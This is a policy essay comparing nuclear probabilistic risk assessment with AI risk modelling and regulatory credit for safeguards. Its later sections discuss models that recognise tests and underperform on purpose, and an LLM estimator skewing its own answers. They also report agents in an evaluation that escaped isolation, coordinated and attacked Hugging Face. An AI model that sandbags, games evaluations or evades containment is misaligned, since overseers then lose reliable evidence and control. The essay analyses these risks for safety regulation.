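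Touzet and colleagues base their proposal partly on a comparison of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They find that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the wider range of risks. They want the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that the guarantees are much harder to provide because developers cannot fully explain how a trained model works, whereas engineers design reactors from known physical principles. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

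The nuclear comparison supports having both parts, although "guarantee" is a strong word for rules such as the single-failure check. These rules show that a plant can cope with specified conditions, and engineers can test much of the equipment involved. Until AI developers can offer something similar, they will have to rely on probabilities more than the NRC does, and will have much less data to support those probabilities.

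### From hacking exercises to probabilities

Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI tested whether experts could turn a capability score into a probability. The researchers considered a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of success without an LLM at 25 percent. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts how that chance would change if the group had an LLM that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty.

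The exercises came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. Experts had 15 minutes per exercise to read about it, give an estimate, discuss it and revise their estimate.

Seven of the 20 invited experts completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts thought that the LLMs available in early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. They estimated a 40 to 65 percent chance with an LLM that could solve the hardest exercises.

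The experts worked in two separate groups, which reached different conclusions. For the fourth exercise, which took the fastest human team about four hours, they gave these estimates:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Group A thought an LLM able to solve such problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought real malware development was too messy for success at isolated exercises to matter much. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 percentage points to 25. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right. The groups disagreed about what the test measured, so more scores from the same test would not have resolved their disagreement.

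### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI then modelled whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. In each, the expected damage per year is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into the network and moving through it.

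Here is an invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $52.8 million |

No single factor rises by more than 60 percent, but the total rises by 164 percent.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Covering every factor at every level of AI capability would have taken 50 estimates per expert, so the researchers skipped steps that already had at least an 85 percent chance of success. Each expert gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence, discussed the answers with the others, and answered again.

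The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Experts whose answers are far from everyone else's should usually be less certain, so the researchers measured the correlation between the width of each expert's range and its distance from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts held unusual views with little extra doubt. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its starting value, possibly because they had overlooked that value.

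For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They compared its estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the LLM's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

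In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for the decreases. The LLM's reasoning was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and its ranges were narrower than those it had been given for attacks without AI. A narrower range leaves out some extreme values, which lowers the mean. Some of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore come from these narrower ranges rather than from any effect of AI on attackers.

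The researchers could not check the totals against real incidents. Attackers do not report their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so even the starting values are uncertain. No data directly link a benchmark score to success in real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the risk models can help set priorities. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20 percent of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60 percent later that year.

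### Safeguards missing from the models

All nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could get around them, but they say an analyst could add the probability that an attacker gains access. If safeguards kept half the groups in the invented example from using AI, expected damage would fall from $52.8 million a year to $36.4 million.

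That calculation does not show a shared cause of failure. If someone publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards, every group can use it. The average might still be $36.4 million, but the actual damage would be close to either $20 million or $52.8 million. A second safeguard that the same trick defeats would add little protection, just as a third diesel generator of the same make adds little to the first two.

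The models also leave out improvements in companies' own defenses. Jackson and some of her co-authors have proposed an alternative that includes defenses and safeguards in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each factor changes the probability of others. An analyst can use it to estimate how a safeguard affects the chance of exceeding a given level of harm. The method is difficult to apply because it requires many estimates. An outcome with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024.

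### Forecasting an epidemic

For biological weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the risk of the final harm directly. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports their estimates of the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and of how various AI capabilities and protective measures would change that chance.

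In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if LLMs reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the increase amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

This is an estimate of harm per year, which capability scores cannot provide, but it can hardly be tested against experience. By the 3/N rule, it would take 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out an annual risk of 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. AI and the defenses against it would change many times in that period.

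Researchers can test some of the steps sooner. In a randomized trial, the organization Active Site measured whether access to LLMs helped novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compares forecasts with the trial's results. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk converged. The trial tested predictions about laboratory skill, but it could not show whether the narrower range of estimates for an epidemic was more accurate, because an attacker would also need to obtain materials, avoid detection and release a pathogen that spreads.

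### Problems the workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues consider validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. The catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can check whether a result changes sharply when they vary an assumption, or compare one step of a model with an experiment, but neither check validates the overall risk estimate. Reactor analysts face the same limit, but they have decades of component records and studies of near misses.

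Another problem is that the steps in an attack are not independent. An AI that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the AI is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.2 chance of success at each step, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.125. The correct answer is (0.2³ + 0.8³) ÷ 2 = 0.26, about twice that. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and most current risk models treat every pair as independent. SaferAI's cyber models reduce the error by linking the steps to benchmark scores and keeping each expert's answers together.

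Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve its estimates. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very complex models, whose results may depend on weakly supported assumptions. They also worried that a fixed attack path would soon be out of date, because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. They generally favoured updating a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, not only on a fixed schedule.

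A study of nine kinds of cyberattack leaves out all the others, so its total is likely to be too low. A company can still use it to decide which attack to defend against first, but not to show that the overall risk is below a limit. Some participants preferred to build several different models and see where the results match. Two models might give different totals for the damage and still rank the same safeguard first. In 1978, the Lewis reviewers similarly advised the NRC to use PRA mainly to rank dangers.

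### Models that recognize tests

The participants also raised the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Unlike a diesel generator, which cannot distinguish a monthly test from a real blackout, an AI model may be able to recognize a test and may behave differently as a result. Wisakanto and colleagues note that red teams, testers who try to make a system misbehave, have a harder time doing so as models get better at detecting tests and adapting to them.

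If a model takes no harmful action in 3,000 independent tests that represent normal use, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on its rate of harmful actions. But if the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour in normal use, and the bound rises to 1 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no bound. Testers may not know how many tests the model recognized, because it can recognize a test without showing any sign.

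Capability tests have the same weakness. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking exercise will seem less dangerous than it is, and a safety case based on its apparent lack of skill will be wrong. Even without deliberate underperformance, a failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out. Workshop participants welcomed tests that more closely resemble real attacks, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated computer networks, which may also be harder for a model to recognize as tests.

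Evaluation awareness could also affect the estimates when researchers use LLMs in place of human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimators are built on the same technology as the systems they assess. A more capable estimator might recognize that its answers will influence how dangerous AI is judged to be, and adjust them accordingly.

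## 2026: whether AI risk estimates could earn regulatory relief

A nuclear licensee can ask the NRC to relax a requirement if its calculated risk is low enough, but AI developers have little opportunity to do the same. Under the European Union's AI Act and the main US state laws on advanced models, extra duties depend on how capable a model is or how much computing went into training it. Better safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, do not remove those duties. The developer considers safeguards later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

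### Contesting systemic-risk status in the EU

The AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model has this status if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its development and use.

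A provider can contest its model's systemic-risk status when it notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* (text as amended to July 2026), the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks for evidence such as benchmark results, the model's size and its training methods. The obligations apply while the Commission considers the case. If the provider wins, it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

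The Commission considers existing or planned mitigations unsuitable grounds for an exemption, because the model still poses the risks that the mitigations have to control. A reactor with an excellent containment still needs a licence for the same reason. A provider that fails to get an exemption can still use its safeguards to meet its duty to reduce the risk.

The Commission also does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so a new model that only equals last year's leaders might avoid that status even if it could do as much damage as they could. The NRC's limit on CDF, by contrast, stays at 10⁻⁴ whatever happens at other plants.

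### Credit in the code of practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, they can add safeguards and reassess the model, which may then qualify for release.

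Signatories must test safeguards more thoroughly when the decision depends on them more, much as the NRC expects a better PRA when a decision relies on it. They must also report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model when testers have drawn out its full capabilities. This resembles the before-and-after calculation behind ΔCDF. But signatories may give their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and the change in risk can't be calculated from those.

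The code also requires a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do, and safeguards that attackers or the model itself might defeat. Signatories should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. They choose the size of the margin themselves and justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

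Developers get some relief for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They do not need outside evaluators for the risk in question, and they can skip publishing a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk, they can also skip the six-monthly update of that report. To qualify, a model must create no materially different route to harm and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial increases. It must also have no known difference, for example in its safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. A model with a much higher score cannot qualify by having stronger safeguards.

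This relief resembles the NRC's treatment of very small risk increases, but it has a weaker basis. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, as long as the signatory knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If both models solve every exercise in a benchmark, their equal scores do not show which is more dangerous. The criteria also set no limit on how much risk may increase over a series of comparisons, the same problem the NRC faced when licensees could make many small changes.

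The code also exempts signatories from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, since stealing the weaker model would add little to what criminals can do.

### State laws and federal bills

Jackson and colleagues summarize two US state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 makes developers of the most advanced models assess whether those models could contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and publish their assessments and precautions. New York's RAISE Act makes large developers disclose their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure, and a developer's duties don't depend on how good its safeguards are.

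Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none was law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would then have to decide how much credit safeguards deserve, because judging whether a model is safe to release requires an assumption about how well its safeguards work.

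### What supports credit in each field

The NRC's willingness to grant relief depends on data, standards and institutions that took decades to build. AI regulators have some of these in partial form:

| Basis for credit | Nuclear plants | AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of harm | CDF and LERF, with limits derived from the safety goals | None. EU estimates may be in words, and California defines a catastrophe but not an acceptable frequency |
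| Failure data | Decades of pooled component records and studies of near misses | Test scores, expert estimates and patchy incident reports |
| Risk model that matches the system in use | A model of each plant, which the owner updates | Models of selected scenarios, often without safeguards |
| Shared standard with peer review | A published PRA standard that the NRC endorses | No agreement on the state of the art |
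| Treatment of common causes | Explicit within systems, weak across them | Most risk models assume independence |
| Monitoring | Owners test equipment, track failures and report events | EU signatories monitor released models and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Independent reviewer who can refuse | NRC staff, before the owner makes most risk-informed changes | The EU can restrict or recall a model after release. The two state laws have no approval step |

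Monitoring is the closest match between nuclear and AI practice. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record every request and test a filter thousands of times a day, while a plant owner may start a backup diesel generator once a month. The developer loses this advantage if it lets people download the model and run it themselves.

The lack of a standard for risk models is a bigger obstacle. The EU code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it would be, so peer reviewers have nothing to compare a model with. Some participants in their workshop wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them. They also warned against letting the same organization advise a developer and later audit it. Another proposal was to give legal protection to developers who disclose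 a risk before they have a fix, because fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure.

Europe now has a regulator with power over model providers, but they don't need its approval in advance. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. At Monticello, by comparison, NRC staff rejected two of the owner's credits before they approved the change.

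Outside testing in Europe is also still developing. A signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, may go ahead without one if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought expert advice on "embedded" evaluations, a term that usually means outside evaluators working inside a developer.

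### A tenfold improvement in a very uncertain total

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much damage criminals will do each year with a particular AI model. An analyst multiplies the same four factors as SaferAI's cyberattack models, with median estimates of 10 criminal groups, 10 attempts per group, a 1 percent chance of success and $1 million in damage per success. The median total is $1 million a year. All these numbers are invented.

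Suppose each factor has a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, so the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1.4. If the four errors are independent, their variances add, and the logarithm of the total has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √4 = 2.8. The total's error factor is then exp(1.645 × 2.8), or 100.

That is the favourable case, in which the errors partly cancel. If an analyst who overestimates one factor tends to overestimate the others too, the error factor could be as high as 10,000.

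A new safeguard then makes attacks ten times less likely to succeed:

| Damage per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Mean | $50 million | $5 million |
| 95th percentile | $100 million | $10 million |
| Chance that damage exceeds $10 million | 21% | 5% |

The improvement is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95th percentile is 10,000 times the 5th both before and after it. The mean, which the NRC compares with its limits, is 50 times the median because it depends heavily on the upper end of the curve.

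Analysts may know the relative reduction in damage much more precisely than the total. The estimates with and without the new safeguard use the same figures for groups, attempts and dollars, so these cancel when the analyst divides one estimate by the other. If tests show that the new safeguard lets through between a fifth and a twentieth as many attacks as before, damage falls to between a fifth and a twentieth of its earlier level, whether that was $10,000 or $100 million. Errors cancel in a similar way when a licensee calculates ΔCDF.

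But the NRC's limits on ΔCDF apply to the absolute change, not the percentage. In this example, the absolute saving could be anywhere from $9,000 to $90 million a year. A regulator could conclude that the new safeguard is much better than the old one, but not that the remaining risk is low enough to drop another requirement.

The factors also cancel only if the safeguard does not change them. If attackers move three in ten of their attacks to another AI model that has no safeguards, the damage falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 of its original level. The reduction is then less than threefold instead of tenfold, even though the safeguard works as well as it did in tests.

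### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Developers often use several safeguards together. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests, a filter screens what users type, and a monitor checks the answers, with each failing 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

But the three safeguards may have been trained on similar examples, so one way of disguising a request could get past all of them. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from this shared cause, the probability that all three fail is 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, about 20 times the first answer.

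| Arrangement | All safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.10% |
| Three safeguards, a fifth of failures shared | 2.05% |
| The same three, with unshared failures halved | 2.01% |
| A fourth safeguard with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| One of the three replaced by an unrelated safeguard | 0.26% |

As with the two diesels, using different kinds of safeguards helps much more than repeating the same kind. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal shared failures, because each would fail 10 percent of the time whether or not they failed together.

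Testing the three safeguards together would show whether their failures are independent. If the developer sends 1,000 harmful requests through all three, it should expect about one to get through if the failures are independent and about 20 if they are not. The developer might finish this test in a day, while the owner of the two diesel generators would need about 40 years of monthly tests to see a single joint failure. AI developers could therefore have better data on this kind of shared cause than nuclear plants do, and a regulator has little reason to accept an estimate made by multiplying separate failure rates when the developer could have measured the joint rate.

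The measured figure would still describe only the requests that testers thought of. Once attackers learn of a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, they can use it every time, and the failure rate for their requests rises from 2 percent to nearly 100 percent. The results can also be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested.

### A barrier that failed for hundreds of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 joined the attack.

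An analyst who assumed that each agent's isolation had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing would have expected about one escape among 1,200 agents, not hundreds. The failures were not independent because, once agents could communicate, what one learned could help the rest.

Wisakanto and colleagues described a related difficulty in 2025. An AI system can discover and exploit failure modes that its designers did not know about, so the probability that a barrier fails may change while the system is running. Unlike floodwater, an AI agent may look for gaps in the measures that contain it.

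The breach is evidence against assuming that isolation works when giving credit for it. A developer that wants credit for isolating its agents should have to show that the isolation holds when many capable agents are trying to get around it. The breach does not give a failure rate for the safeguards on AI products in everyday use, because it is only one event and it happened in an evaluation of hacking.

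### A baseline that lasted eight months

Estimating how much a safeguard reduces risk requires a baseline, which is the risk without that safeguard. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how quickly a baseline can become obsolete. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised a hardened network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

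The test conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore measure capability, not the damage that criminals would do. Even so, an analyst who in April had put the chance of success against such a network near zero would have had to redo that estimate by December. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which also matters for a risk model because cheap attacks allow more attempts.

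If capability gains double the expected damage every four months, a tenfold improvement in safeguards offsets only about 13 months of progress. The updates that Part 53 requires every five years would be too infrequent for AI. The EU code's reports are better suited because they are due every six months, and signatories must also update them when capabilities change materially. But an update after release may come too late to prevent harm, especially if people have already downloaded the model.

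### How much credit to give

If regulators compared a developer's risk estimate with a preset limit, as Touzet and colleagues suggest, any safeguard that lowered the estimate could get full credit. Developers could choose the cheapest effective combination of safeguards, and they would get no credit for an expensive safeguard that didn't reduce risk.

The main objection is that the estimates of total risk are not good enough. Jackson and colleagues warn that many risk models may give only a lower bound, while a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. A developer would also have an incentive to look for pessimistic assumptions to remove, as Monticello's owner did, and reviewers would have no accepted standard to cite if they objected.

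Touzet and colleagues think the probability of the most severe harms must be zero, so for those harms they want guarantees as well as estimates of total risk. This is stricter than nuclear regulation, which has never required zero risk. No AI developer can yet provide such a guarantee.

At the other extreme, regulators could give no credit until the data improve. Touzet and colleagues describe a precedent in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. The Navy certifies submarines on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, and does not accept PRA for this purpose because nobody can verify the result. Lochbaum made a similar proposal in 2000, when he called for a halt to risk-based relief. The NRC's advisers rejected it, but they could point to years of component data, which AI lacks.

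A better reply in the case of AI is that developers already take credit for safeguards whenever they release a model that they would consider too dangerous without them. If regulators refused to examine these judgements, developers would still make them, with less outside scrutiny. The SUBSAFE approach also needs a fixed list of requirements to certify against, and there is no agreed list of safeguards that would make an advanced model safe. Developers have less reason to measure their safeguards well if they can gain nothing from doing so. Under 50.69, the prospect of relief gave plant owners a reason to build full earthquake PRAs.

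A third option is to give limited credit for relative reductions in risk. The reasoning comes from Jackson and colleagues, who argue that the evidence a risk model needs depends on how it is used. A rough estimate may be enough to choose between two safeguards but not to enforce a limit on total risk. The NRC made a similar distinction in 1979, when it let staff use PRA to compare designs but not as the principal basis for decisions.

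For example, a developer might want to replace human review of suspicious requests with an automated monitor. A regulator could agree if outside evaluators, including some who know how the monitor works, tested it together with the other safeguards and found that the number of harmful requests getting through did not rise. The credit would end when the developer released a more capable model or someone found a way past the monitor, and the developer would have to remain able to bring the reviewers back.

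Limited credit has two weaknesses. Showing that a monitor is as good as human review does not show that either is adequate, so it cannot justify removing a whole layer of protection or releasing a more dangerous model. The tests may also cost more than the relief is worth, as the nuclear industry feared in 1997, especially if a new model cancels the credit every few months.

Even so, limited credit is the easiest of the three options to defend on present evidence, because it depends on a comparison that evaluators can test. It would work only if the regulator enforced the conditions. At Davis-Besse, NRC officials had a risk estimate above their own limits and still let the plant keep running. Credit for an AI safeguard would be safer if it expired automatically, so that the developer had to make a new case to keep it.
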